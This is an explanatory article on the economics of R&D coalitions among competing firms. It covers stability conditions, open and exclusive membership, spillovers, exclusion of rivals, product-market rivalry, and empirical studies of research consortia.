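# Stability and membership of R&amp;D coalitions among competing firms

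## What is an R&D coalition, and when is it stable?

An R&D coalition is a group of firms that share or coordinate research while still competing in the product market. It is also called an alliance, and economists call it a research joint venture when the firms set it up by formal agreement. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, Katz (1986) analyses a version in which firms agree to share both the costs and the results of a project before starting it.

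*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives three examples of R&D cooperation: Europe's ESPRIT programme in information technology, Japan's Very Large-Scale Integration programme in chipmaking, and the American consortium Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The companies share basic information and effort at the research stage but remain rivals in the marketplace. Some partners also agree on common policies for their products, which is closer to a cartel and goes beyond an R&D coalition in the strict sense.

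The firms in a coalition are its members, and the other firms in the same industry are outsiders. A coalition with no outsiders is industry-wide (the theory papers call it the "grand coalition"), and such coalitions seem to be rare. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites a 1986 study by Combs of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which included an entire industry. The sample is small and old, but it raises the question of why some firms stay out, or are left out, if joint research is profitable.

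### What a member gains and what it risks

Rival firms that fund research separately tend to pay twice for the same cheap projects, which a coalition could pay for once. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) models this with two firms and a range of projects ordered from cheap to expensive. Both firms invest in the cheapest projects and neither invests in the most expensive, but their choices may differ on the projects in between.

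Members also pool their knowledge. Atallah reports a study of Japanese research consortia in which the motive R&D managers named most often for taking part was access to other members' complementary knowledge. Saving money may therefore not be the main reason firms join.

Admitting a new member is risky because it is also a competitor, and joining makes it a stronger one. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) assumes that each firm starts with one unit of know-how and that every member of a venture can use the whole pool. When a sixth firm joins a venture of five, each existing member goes from five units to six, while the newcomer goes from one to six. Every member's costs fall, but the newcomer's fall by much more, so the existing members may end up with lower profits than before.

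### Spillovers and Cournot competition

Some of the benefit of research reaches firms that paid nothing for it. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, lists leaks, employees who change jobs, and weak patents as the usual channels. The spillover rate, s, is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches another firm without payment. It ranges from 0 (none of the benefit reaches the other firm) to 1 (all of it does).

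Calculating profits from this requires an assumption about how the firms compete. Most of the models here use Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price then depends on how much they all produce. The market is in equilibrium when no firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

A small example in the linear model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin combines the two ideas. Two firms sell identical products, so product-market rivalry, r, is at its maximum of 1, where 0 means separate markets. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm then produces 20 units and earns 400. Suppose firm 1's research cuts its own unit cost by 6. The example ignores the cost of the research.

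| Spillover rate s | Unit cost, firm 1 | Unit cost, firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 0 | 34 | 40 | 576 | 324 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 37 | 529 | 400 |
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 484 | 484 |

Firm 2 did no research in any of these rows. With no spillover it loses, because a cheaper rival expands and pushes the price down. With full spillover it gains. At s = 0.5 the cost saving and the stronger rival cancel exactly. In the general formula, if the firms' own research cuts their costs by x₁ and x₂, firm 2 produces

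q₂ = [(a − A) + (2 − s)x₂ + (2s − 1)x₁] / 3b,

where a and b describe demand and A is the starting cost. The term in firm 1's research, (2s − 1)x₁, changes sign at one half. That exact threshold belongs to the two-firm linear case with identical products, but the tug between the two effects turns up in nearly every model of R&D coalitions.

### The order of decisions

The standard model is a game in three stages:

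1. Firms choose whether to be members.
2. Firms choose how much to spend on research. Members set their spending to maximise their joint profit, and each outsider looks after its own.
3. All firms, members included, compete separately in the product market by choosing output (or, in some versions, price).

Atallah puts membership first because only a venture's participants decide how it shares information, and they can't do so until membership is settled. Output comes last because a firm's production costs depend on the results of the research.

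Theorists solve the game from the last stage to the first, because a firm deciding whether to join must compare its profit inside the coalition with its profit outside, and both depend on what every firm will later spend and produce. They begin with the market, working out each firm's output for any set of costs. Those outputs give profits as a function of research spending, which theorists use to find how much firms would spend for any given coalition size. They can then calculate what a member and an outsider each earn at every size, and use these profits to determine whether firms would join. Working backwards also rules out empty threats. A firm cannot frighten others into joining by threatening to flood the market if doing so would hurt it when the time came.

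In the second stage, cooperation can raise research spending even though the firms stop duplicating each other's work. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin studied two firms with fixed membership and found that cooperation raises spending when s is above 0.5 and lowers it when s is below 0.5. Firms that decide jointly count the effect of their research on the partner, which is a benefit at high spillovers and a loss of sales at low ones (see the table above).

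### Internal and external stability

The usual test of whether a coalition will last comes from a model of cartels without R&D. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry of n identical firms, of which k form a cartel and set the price. The other firms take that price as given and sell whatever amount is most profitable. Cartel members restrict their output to keep the price up. Outsiders get the same price without restricting theirs, so they earn more than members at any given cartel size. George Stigler made the same observation about mergers in 1950, writing that the promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

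It seems to follow that any such cartel must fall apart. d'Aspremont and colleagues pointed out that it does not, because the argument compares the wrong numbers. When a member leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price drops. The leaver therefore has to compare its present profit with what an outsider earns next to a *smaller* cartel. Write M(k) for a member's profit and O(k) for an outsider's profit when the coalition has k members. The two conditions are:

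- Internal stability (no member would earn more by leaving): M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)
- External stability (no outsider would earn more by joining): O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

A coalition that meets both is stable. By convention an industry-wide coalition passes the external test automatically, as there is nobody left to join.

Their paper includes an example in which demand is n(1 − p) at price p and producing q units costs q²/2. With five firms, those formulas give the following profits, in thousandths:

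| Members k | Member's profit M(k) | Outsider's profit O(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125.0 |
| 1 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 2 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| 3 | 137.4 | 150.9 |
| 4 | 148.8 | 177.2 |
| 5 | 166.7 | – |

Three members is the stable size. A member that left would drop from 137.4 to 135.6, and an outsider that joined would drop from 150.9 to 148.8. At two members an outsider gains by joining, and at four a member gains by leaving. In a full cartel (bottom row), all five firms would do better than any firm does in the stable arrangement, outsiders included, but any one of them could get 177.2 by leaving. In this example, d'Aspremont and colleagues find that three is the only stable size whenever there are at least four firms, so in a large industry the cartel is a negligible fraction of the whole.

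They also proved that some stable size always exists in their model when the number of firms is finite. They did this by starting with a cartel of one, adding a firm whenever an outsider would gain by joining, and stopping when none would.

Economists later applied both conditions to R&D coalitions, with M and O now determined by the research and market stages. The test considers only one firm moving at a time. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2013) repeats an old objection, that several members might gain by leaving together even when none would gain by leaving alone. Atallah adds that the approach gives the size of a lasting coalition but does very little to explain how it formed or which firms are in it. The question of which firms are in it is meaningless when firms are identical, but it may be the most important one for real firms.

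### Open and exclusive membership

The definition of external stability above assumes open membership, which means any firm that accepts the terms may join without the members' consent. Yi formalises this by having all firms announce an "address" at the same time. Firms that announce the same address form a coalition, so an outsider can join by announcing the members' address.

Under exclusive membership, existing members can refuse an applicant. In the strict version that Yi takes from Francis Bloch, one firm proposes a coalition. It forms only if every proposed member agrees, and no other firm can join afterward. Real ventures have had similar rules. At MCC, according to Atallah, members voted on whether to let another firm buy shares.

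The power to refuse changes the stability test. In Atallah's formulation a coalition can now be stable even though outsiders are eager to join, so long as the members would lose by admitting one. The external condition becomes

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), or M(k) ≥ M(k + 1), or both.

He also requires that members not gain by expelling someone, M(k) ≥ M(k − 1). These additions make no difference in the cartel example, because each firm that joins raises the members' profits, so no cartel would turn an applicant away. They matter when a new member lowers the existing members' profits, as in the venture of five above.

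The predicted size of a coalition depends heavily on such rules. *Stable Coalitions* examines many combinations of membership rules, orders of moves and payoffs, and finds outcomes ranging from a few signatories to full cooperation. A predicted size therefore means little without the rules assumed.

### Harm or help to outsiders

Yi (1997) also distinguished between coalitions that harm outside firms, giving them a reason to join, and coalitions that help outside firms, giving them a reason to stay out. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) describe this difference as crucial to whether coalition formation succeeds. In their account, harm to outsiders tends to produce large stable coalitions, while help tends to produce small ones because outsiders free-ride, benefiting from what the members produce without joining.

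The cartel helps outsiders by keeping the price high. An R&D coalition can help or hurt them, depending largely on the spillover rate. If the know-how stays inside the coalition, members' costs fall, they expand, and outsiders lose sales, as firm 2 did at s = 0. If most of it spills over to outsiders, they get lower production costs for free, as firm 2 did at s = 1.

An industry-wide coalition can thus fail to form because members refuse applicants or because firms decline to apply. The first problem arises in Yi's joint-venture model, where a growing venture harms the firms outside it. Full membership is the only stable outcome there when entry is open, but typically not the outcome when members can refuse applicants. The second arises when research has high spillovers. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) finds that the industry-wide coalition is then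 rarely an equilibrium under either rule. Requiring members to admit all applicants can solve the first problem but not the second, for which Yi suggests that governments subsidise the consortium to draw more firms in.

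## When do members keep rivals out?

Members refuse an applicant when its entry would lower the market price by more than it lowers their own costs. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, studied firms that first form associations to cut their costs and then compete. He found that the associations differ in size and that the outcome is inefficient. Yi extended the analysis to more general demand and cost conditions. In both models, the know-how already exists, nobody pays for research, and firms only decide whom to share it with.

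### From pooled know-how to profit

Suppose N firms sell identical products and pool their know-how as in Yi's venture described earlier, with each member contributing one unit. Each unit of know-how a firm can use lowers its cost of making one product by 1. If that cost is c₀ without any know-how, it is c₀ − 1 for a firm on its own and c₀ − 4 for a member of a four-firm coalition. Yi notes that the firms' knowledge can overlap without changing the analysis, as long as each firm has something unique to contribute.

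The price is a − X, where X is the output of all the firms together. A firm that makes one more unit earns the margin on it (price minus unit cost), but it also pushes the price down by 1 on everything it already sells. It stops expanding when the two cancel, which happens when its output q equals its margin:

q = a − X − c

Profit is margin times output, so it equals q². Adding up the equation for all N firms gives total output, once we know the sum of their costs. A coalition of n firms has n members that each save n, so it takes n² off that sum. Write S for the total of these squares over all coalitions, counting a firm alone as a coalition of one, and A for a − c₀. Then

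X = (NA + S) / (N + 1)

and putting this into the first equation, with c = c₀ − n, gives

profit = q² = [(A + (N + 1)n − S) / (N + 1)]²

A firm gains as its own coalition grows but loses as S grows, because S measures how much the whole industry saves. The firm's own coalition contributes n² to S, and this eventually grows faster than the gain from coalition size, (N + 1)n. A coalition can therefore become larger than its members want.

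The formula works only if every firm produces something. Yi shows that this requires A to be above N² − 3N + 1, which is 11 for five firms.

### Five firms

With N = 5 and A = 20, there are seven ways for the firms to group themselves:

| Coalition sizes | S | Profit of each firm in the largest coalition | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 12.25 | – |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 17.36 | 10.03 |
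| 2, 2, 1 | 9 | 14.69 | 8.03 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 20.25 | 6.25 |
| 3, 2 | 13 | 17.36 | 10.03 |
| 4, 1 | 17 | 20.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 17.36 | – |

When four members face one outsider, each member earns 20.25 and the outsider earns 2.25. If the outsider joined, all five firms would earn 17.36 each. The newcomer would gain four units of know-how and each existing member only one. Industry output would rise from 19.5 to 20.83, so the price would fall by 1.33, but the existing members' unit cost would fall by only 1. Their margin would shrink from 4.5 to 4.17 and they would sell less, so they refuse to admit the outsider.

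Members that reject a new applicant would have welcomed earlier ones. When one firm joins and brings the coalition to k members, each existing member's output changes by (N + 3 − 2k)/(N + 1). If N = 5, a firm that starts alone gains 2/3 in output from its first partner and 1/3 from its second, gains nothing from its third, and loses 1/3 from its fourth.

The four firms don't need to agree on prices for this to work. They compete with one another as before, and the price stays high because the outsider's costs stay high. Yi describes this as one of the strategies economists call "raising rivals' costs". He had in mind disputes such as Visa's refusal to admit the company behind the Discover card.

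In a smaller market, the members can drive a rival out by refusing to admit it. At A = 10, the excluded firm produces nothing and the four members earn 7.84 each, compared with 6.25 if they admit it. Yi finds that in such markets the members admit everyone only if A is below 1, when the market would barely exist without the pooled know-how.

The mobile phone industry may offer a real example. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Contractually Stable Alliances*, cite research on Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel, which made their patents on the GSM standard available to one another but not to Philips, Bull or Telia. The five had 85 percent of the market for GSM infrastructure and handsets in 1996. That fits the model, but they might have dominated anyway, so their market share doesn't show how much they gained by excluding rivals.

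### Unanimous consent

The table shows that four firms would refuse a fifth, but not that four would form a coalition to begin with. Predicting that requires rules for how coalitions form. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, set out the strict form of exclusive membership described earlier. The firms move in a fixed order, and a firm that refuses an invitation must make a counter-proposal. Once a coalition has formed, its members cannot leave, and the remaining firms repeat the process among themselves.

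Each proposer has to consider what the firms it leaves out will do next. In the table, a coalition of four earns 20.25 per member. A coalition of three would earn the same if the other two firms stayed separate, but they would pair up, because that raises their own profit from 6.25 to 10.03. This lowers the three firms' profit to 17.36 per member. Adding a fourth member is therefore worthwhile, because it keeps that firm from pairing up with the fifth.

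The profit formula also shows when whole coalitions gain from merging. If a coalition of size s merges with one of size t, each member of the first changes its output by t(N + 1 − 2s)/(N + 1). This change is positive if s is below (N + 1)/2, whatever the size of the other coalition. Firms therefore want their coalition to merge only if it contains less than about half the industry.

Once the first coalition has more than half the firms, then, the rest will form a single coalition of N − k. The first proposer chooses k to make

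(N + 1)k − k² − (N − k)²

as large as possible. The maximum is at k = (3N + 1)/4, rounded to the nearest whole number. That is four firms out of five, seven out of nine, or ten out of thirteen. The industry ends up with one coalition of about three-quarters of the firms and a smaller one of the leftovers.

The binding commitment matters here because members might otherwise gain by expelling a firm. When nine firms are split into coalitions of seven and two, six of the seven would earn more by expelling the other if it then stayed on its own, but less if it joined the pair. A coalition's stability can therefore depend on what its members expect an expelled firm to do.

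### Open membership

If members cannot refuse anyone, the same five firms form a single coalition. When four firms are in a coalition, the fifth raises its profit from 2.25 to 17.36 by joining, and no firm then wants to leave. When the industry splits into coalitions of three and two, either firm in the smaller one can raise its profit from 10.03 to 20.25 by switching to the larger. Yi proves that in the general model a firm always gains by moving to a coalition at least as large as its own, so no arrangement with several coalitions is stable.

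The proof covers only moves by one firm at a time. Four of the five members of the full coalition would each gain by leaving together to form a new one, as long as the fifth did not join them. Open membership allows the fifth firm to join, and it would choose to do so. Mauleon and colleagues note that under open membership no arrangement is stable against every possible joint move.

The result also depends on the firms being alike. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) shows this with an example of four firms that differ in how much each additional member lowers their costs. If the savings per member are 1, 3, 5 and 6, the firm with the smallest saving stays out, although the other three cannot refuse it. Joining would cut its cost by 3, but it would also cut its rivals' costs by 3, 5 and 6. If the second firm's saving is 2 instead of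 3, there is no equilibrium, because some firm always wants to move. Open membership may therefore fail to attract firms that would gain much less from the pooled know-how than their rivals.

### What exclusion costs

Yi proves that buyers, and society as a whole, do best when every firm is in one coalition. All costs are then lowest and output is highest. In his example with four firms and A = 6, unanimous consent produces a coalition of three and leaves one firm outside. The total in the table is all profits plus the buyers' surplus, which is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

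| | All four together | Three against one |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each member | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| Profit of the outsider | – | 0.04 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32.00 | 23.12 |
| Total | 48.00 | 37.68 |

Exclusion lowers the total by 21.5%. The three members together gain 2.52, but buyers lose 8.88 and the outsider loses 3.96, nearly everything it had.

The size of the loss depends heavily on A. All four firms are active only if A is above 5, so at A = 6 the outsider is close to leaving the market, and the pooled know-how is large compared with everything else. At A = 20, Yi's formula gives a loss of 11.0%.

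Regulators sometimes push for a wider coalition on grounds like these. In the early 1990s, three groups were competing to have the US Federal Communications Commission adopt their high-definition television systems. According to Yi, they merged into one "Grand Alliance" in 1993 at the strong urging of the Commission, which argued that combining the best parts of each system would give a better standard sooner. The case fits the model only loosely, because the groups were competing for a single official standard and two of the three might have ended up with nothing.

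### Entry fees

If the newcomer gains more than the members lose, it could pay them to let it in. With five firms and A = 20, the fifth firm gains 15.11 by joining (17.36 − 2.25) and the other four lose 11.56 in total. Any fee between those amounts can leave all five better off, so the members should agree to admit the fifth firm if they can bargain with it.

The firms would still have to agree on a figure within that range. In *Endogenous Coalitions Formations Through Technology Transfers and Fair Prices*, Ferrer, Owen and Valognes (2011) study a similar problem, in which rivals license technology to one another. They compute fair prices with a version of the Shapley value, a formula that pays each participant according to its average contribution to the groups it could join.

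In a smaller market no such price exists. At A = 11.5 the outsider earns almost nothing and would gain 7.56 by joining, but the four members would lose 7.78. When A is below 12, the five firms earn less in total if they all join than if one stays out. Joining turns a firm that hardly produces into a full-strength competitor, and the industry loses more from the fall in the market price than it gains from the newcomer's lower costs. Part of that loss is a gain to buyers, who take no part in the negotiation.

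This is the basis of Yi's claim that side payments do not remove the motive to exclude. With five firms, the claim holds only for A between 11 and 12, because all five are active only above 11 and a fee removes the motive from 12 upward. The range is wider with more firms. Ten firms are all active once A exceeds 71, but nine members and one outsider earn more in total than ten members would until A reaches 184.5.

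Fees can also be justified as a way to make latecomers contribute to know-how that early members may have paid for. Yi accepts that argument but points out that members of a large venture have a reason to charge more than it would justify, since too high a fee keeps firms out just as a refusal would. He also suggests that large firms would want small ones to pay more than their share. When American chipmakers founded the research consortium Sematech, each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Small firms complained that this discriminated against them. Under these limits, any firm with sales below $100 million paid more than 1%, while any firm with sales above $1.5 billion paid less.

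### When another firm's know-how is worth more

So far each additional unit of know-how has lowered costs by the same amount. Suppose instead that when the last firm in the industry joins, each existing member's unit cost falls by d and the newcomer's falls by D. In the linear Cournot model, each existing member's output then changes by

(2d − D) / (N + 1)

The members gain only if the newcomer's saving is less than twice their own. This holds for any number of firms, provided they all produce. Yi's Examples 2 to 4 vary the way in which know-how lowers costs, and for a fifth firm applying to a coalition of four they give the following:

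| Effect of n units of know-how | Saving of each existing member | Saving of the newcomer | Do the four admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls by n (the case above) | 1 | 4 | No |
| Cost falls by n² (Example 2) | 9 | 24 | No |
| Cost falls by eⁿ (Example 3) | 93.8 | 145.7 | Yes |
| Cost is 1/n (Example 4) | 0.05 | 0.80 | No |

In Example 2, the cost falls by n raised to some power above 1. With a power of 2, the large coalition still has roughly three-quarters of the firms, almost the same as in the earlier result. With a power of 10, it includes every firm in industries of up to 14 firms, and about 91% of the firms in very large industries. With a power of 100, it includes every firm in industries of up to 144 firms.

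The exponential case, Example 3, always leads to an industry-wide coalition, because each new unit is worth more than all the earlier ones together. In Example 4, returns diminish, so members of a large coalition have little to learn from other firms, and the industry can split into more than two groups. Ten firms would form coalitions of six, three and one.

Members will therefore voluntarily admit everybody only if the returns rise very steeply. They might rise that steeply for patents that are useless unless a firm has all of them. Diminishing returns, and therefore exclusion, seem more likely for research teams that know many of the same things. All these examples assume identical products, and members have less to fear from admitting a firm whose products differ from theirs.

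### Investment and collusion

Yi deliberately leaves out investment, so the 21.5% loss includes only the forgone benefit of sharing what firms already know. Letting any firm join later and use the whole pool spreads existing know-how most widely, but it gives early members less reason to build up the pool, so there may be less know-how to share.

Yi also concludes that total research investment could be lower in a single industry-wide coalition than in several competing ones. In this model, one firm's investment harms its rivals, so members who set their investment jointly would invest less, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found for low spillovers. High spillovers can also change how membership rules compare. In separate work on research coalitions with spillovers, Yi finds that exclusive membership leads to more investment across the industry than open membership.

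The model also rules out collusion in the product market. That is a strong assumption because, as Sovinsky points out in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, many members of research joint ventures are rivals and could use the venture to collude.

If the four members in the earlier example also set their output jointly, as a cartel would, they would want the fifth firm to join instead of keeping it out. With A = 20, they would each earn 20.25 against the outsider, the same as before, but 31.25 in a cartel of all five. The fifth firm would earn 36 by staying outside, though, for the same reason that outsiders did better than members in the cartel example of d'Aspremont and colleagues.

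## How does product-market rivalry limit the size of an alliance?

The less two firms' products compete, the less one firm loses when the other's costs fall. The exclusion results so far assume identical products, which is the hardest case for a large alliance. Bloch also worked out what happens when products differ. The price of a firm's product is then

p = a − q − ry

where q is the firm's own output, y is the combined output of all the other firms, and r is rivalry, from 0 (separate markets) to 1 (identical products). Selling one more unit lowers a firm's own price by 1, and one more unit from any rival lowers it by r.

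### The size of the larger coalition

Everything else is as before, including the rule of unanimous consent, and a firm still expands until its output equals its margin. Solving for all N firms together, a member of a coalition of n produces

q = [(2 − r)A + (2 + (N − 1)r)n − rS] / [(2 − r)(2 + (N − 1)r)]

with A and S as defined earlier. The first proposer chooses a size k, knowing that the remaining firms will form one coalition of N − k. It therefore makes

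(2 + (N − 1)r)k − r[k² + (N − k)²]

as large as possible, and the maximum is at

k = (3N − 1)/4 + 1/(2r)

Yi reports this formula from Bloch. For identical products (r = 1), it gives the three-quarters rule. It equals N at r = 2/(N + 1), so all firms join if r is at or below that value.

That threshold allows fractional numbers of firms. In whole numbers, the best alliance size is the one nearest to the formula's value, so all N firms join as long as that value exceeds N − ½. This raises the cut-off to r = 2/(N − 1), which is 1/2 instead of 1/3 for five firms and 0.22 instead of 0.18 for ten.

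| Rivalry r | Formula, N = 5 | Members | Formula, N = 10 | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4 | 7.75 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 4.33 | 4 | 8.08 | 8 |
| 0.45 | 4.61 | 5 | 8.36 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 5.00 | 5 | 8.75 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 5.50 | 5 | 9.25 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 6.00 | 5 | 9.75 | 10 |

Weaker rivalry adds the same number of firms to the coalition whatever the size of the industry. Reducing rivalry from r = 1 to r = 0.2 adds two to the formula for coalition size. This is enough to include every firm in an industry of ten, but in an industry of a hundred the coalition grows only from 75 to 77.

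### Why the threshold falls as firms are added

Suppose the last firm in the industry applies to join all the others. As before, d is the fall in each existing member's unit cost and D is the fall in the newcomer's. Each existing member's output changes by

(2d − rD) / [(2 − r)(2 + (N − 1)r)]

so the members gain if rD is less than 2d. With identical products this is the earlier condition that the newcomer must save less than twice what they save. Rivalry scales down the newcomer's saving, because only a fraction r of its extra output bears on their prices.

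In Bloch's model, each member learns one new thing when a firm joins, so d is always 1. The last firm to join learns everything the others know, so D is N − 1 and grows with the number of firms in the industry. In a larger industry, admitting the last firm therefore creates a stronger competitor, and its product must overlap less with the members' products for them to gain.

The threshold also depends on how much extra know-how is worth. If costs fall with the square of the know-how (Yi's Example 2), four members admit a fifth when r is below 0.75. If returns to know-how diminish as in his Example 4, they admit a fifth only when r is below 0.125.

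With five firms, A = 20 and r = 1/3, four members facing one outsider earn 54.46 each, and the outsider earns 31.14. If the outsider joins, each of the five earns 56.25. The newcomer gains far more than the existing members, but they also gain a little, whereas with identical products they lost by admitting it.

Yi also examines firms that set prices instead of quantities. If demand is linear and returns to know-how do not diminish, he again finds that unanimous consent leads either to one industry-wide coalition or to two of unequal size. Under open membership, all firms still join one coalition.

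The cut-off is somewhat lower under price competition, though. With Bloch's demand function, four members admit a fifth firm only if r is below about 0.42, compared with 0.5 under Cournot competition. With ten firms, the figures are 0.21 and 0.22. Price competition is fiercer at any given r, so a cheaper rival takes more from the members.

The analysis so far assumes that r is the same for every pair of firms. In a real industry, a firm may have one close rival and several distant ones, so the members of an alliance may object to one applicant but welcome the others.

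### When members do new research together

Firms in Bloch's model share knowledge they already have, whereas those in Katz's model must also produce it. After Katz's firms decide whether to join, the members agree on how to split research costs and how much of the results to share, a stage that the standard game lacks.

Katz finds that if every firm joins, members share their research as fully as is technically possible. They can then set the cost shares to reach the amount of research they want, because each member does more research when it pays a smaller part of its own research bill.

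The more of a shared cost saving firms can keep, the more research they want. With five Cournot firms and identical products, a small saving that all five get is worth a fifth as much to each firm as one that it alone gets. If the products are weaker substitutes (r = 1/3), the shared saving is worth 56% as much. Buyers get much of the rest through lower prices. When firms with constant unit costs compete on price with identical products, a shared saving is worth nothing to them, so they have no reason to pay for it.

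Katz therefore concludes that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when rivalry is low. It also helps if research leaks even without cooperation, a high degree of sharing is feasible, and the agreement covers basic research. His conclusion concerns the effects of such an agreement, whereas Bloch's threshold concerns whether one forms. Close rivals could form an industry-wide agreement and use it to do less research. Katz shows, for instance, that a royalty-free cross-licensing agreement lowers innovation however many firms sign it, even though sharing makes the research more efficient.

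Full membership can also arise in Katz's model, but for a different reason than in Bloch's. Each firm decides for itself whether to join, and the members have no veto. Katz finds that every firm may join if outsiders receive no spillovers and a coalition of all but one would do more effective research than firms working separately. If the last firm stayed out, all its rivals would have lower costs than it does, so it wants to join.

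Greenlee (2005), in *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, studies partners that share their results but do not maximise joint profit. In this setting, large ventures are more profitable than small ones, and a venture does better when its rivals are dispersed than when they team up. Likewise, among Bloch's five firms, a coalition of three earns less if the other two pair up. When members can limit entry, Greenlee predicts at most three ventures over much of the range of spillover rates. He also finds that such ventures improve welfare when spillovers are low, but that banning them is beneficial when spillovers are high.

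Sharing new results also makes later competition tougher, which is the central problem in Lin's *Equilibrium Research Joint Ventures* (2008). Lin uses the same kind of sequential bargaining as Bloch and finds that, unless research is cheap, a single venture forms with only some of the firms. This venture is larger than would maximise profit per member but smaller than would be best for society.

Surprisingly, cheap research leads to full membership, even though there is less cost to share. This may be because outsiders can then easily do the research themselves, so the members gain little by keeping them out.

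| | What members share | Can members refuse a firm? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch | Existing know-how | Yes | One or two coalitions; all firms join only if rivalry is low |
| Katz | Costs and results of new research | No | All firms may join if outsiders learn nothing |
| Greenlee | Results, with no joint profit target | Yes | Often no more than three ventures |
| Lin | Results of costly research | Yes | One venture of some firms, or of all if research is cheap |

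The membership rule probably matters most for the contrast between Bloch and Katz. In both models a firm left outside a large coalition can suffer badly, but this leads to full membership only where a firm can join without the members' consent. Greenlee's and Lin's predictions are harder to compare with Bloch's because they change several other assumptions at once. Greenlee adds spillovers and Lin adds the cost of research. None of the four gives a number that can be applied to a real industry without first measuring how much a firm would lose if a rival's costs fell.

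### Which firms join in practice

None of the 27 agreements that Combs examined covered a whole industry. This is consistent with the exclusion models but is weak evidence for them. Even if one agreement in twenty were industry-wide, a random sample of 27 would contain none about a quarter of the time.

Atallah also lists several reasons other than a refusal why a firm might be missing from an alliance. It may be pursuing a different technology, be unusually secretive, or prefer to use the results without paying. A very broad agreement may also attract more attention from antitrust authorities. A count of agreements cannot distinguish between these reasons.

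Atallah cites another 1986 study, by Peck, which found that the industry-wide ventures that do exist generally deal with regulatory problems. That would fit the low-rivalry result if firms gain little by handling a common regulation better than their competitors, though a regulator may also have pressed them to cooperate.

Sakakibara (2002), in *Formation of R&D consortia*, studied how often 312 Japanese firms in 74 industries joined consortia between 1969 and 1992. Firms in industries with weak competition joined at a higher rate, as the models would suggest. But firms that met other firms in product markets more often also joined at a higher rate, which seems to conflict with the models.

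The two results may be compatible. A diversified company meets many others without competing fiercely with any of them, and firms that meet often may trust each other more easily. A participation rate also doesn't show whether a firm that did not take part had applied.

When firms have to choose between alliances, rivalry may decide which one they join. In 1988 two groups of computer companies were sponsoring competing standards for the Unix operating system. In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, Axelrod and colleagues (1995) used their theory to estimate which alliance each of nine companies would choose. They assumed that companies prefer larger alliances but dislike being allied with rivals, particularly close ones. They then looked for arrangements in which no company would want to switch alliances.

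Because closeness varies from pair to pair, this theory can predict which firms will ally, unlike a model of identical firms. There are 256 ways to divide nine companies into at most two groups, so a prediction would be unlikely to come close to the actual line-up by luck. Still, this is one episode, and the theory assumes that firms dislike allying with close rivals. Companies may also have avoided their closest rivals' alliance because it backed a technology that suited them less. Because the companies were choosing between two standards, their choices are weak evidence about whether they would have refused to do research together.

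### Do close rivals do worse once they have joined?

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied government-sponsored consortia that began in Japan between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable data. They counted members' patents in each consortium's target technologies before and after it started, to find which kinds of consortium were followed by more patenting.

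The measure of rivalry uses market-share data for 591 narrow product markets. For each pair of members, it takes the share of one firm's markets in which the other also competed, then averages over the pairs. Technological closeness is measured separately, by the similarity of the firms' patent portfolios. Separating the two matters because firms that sell similar products often use similar technology, which may make cooperation more useful.

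A negative estimate below means consortia of closer rivals produced fewer patents. As a rough guide, chance is an unlikely explanation for an estimate at least twice the size of its standard error.

| Comparison | Observations | Estimate for product-market closeness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between consortia, Japanese patents | 145 | −0.625 | 0.315 |
| Same firm in different consortia, Japanese patents | 1,910 | −0.216 | 0.270 |
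| Same firm in different consortia, change in US patents | 1,910 | −0.474 | 0.162 |
| Also comparing firms within the same consortium, US patents | 1,086 | −0.464 | 0.318 |
| Consortia with survey data on their organisation | 531 | 0.190 to 0.685 | 0.491 to 0.505 |

In the first estimate, a consortium whose members were one standard deviation closer in the product market produced about 10% fewer patents, while one whose members were one standard deviation closer in technology produced about 22% more. The effect of technological closeness stayed positive and statistically significant throughout, but the effect of product-market closeness weakened in the stricter comparisons and changed sign in the sample with survey data. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that they may have measured product-market closeness less accurately than technological closeness.

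The way these consortia formed could also hide an effect of rivalry. The government generally looked for firms with complementary research, and the consortia often brought together firms that were not direct rivals. An average member met another member in only 17% of its product markets. The data therefore include few alliances that should struggle according to the theory, and none that failed to form because the firms were close rivals. If rivalry mainly stops firms from joining, a study of those that did join will understate its effect.

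Patents are an imperfect measure of success here too. Before 1990, consortia owned many of the patents that came directly out of their work, so a member had a reason to hold back a useful discovery until the consortium ended. Members' patenting rose in the later years, which fits that explanation. Close rivals might have had more reason to hold back than other firms, and if so, some of the apparent harm from rivalry would reflect delayed patenting.

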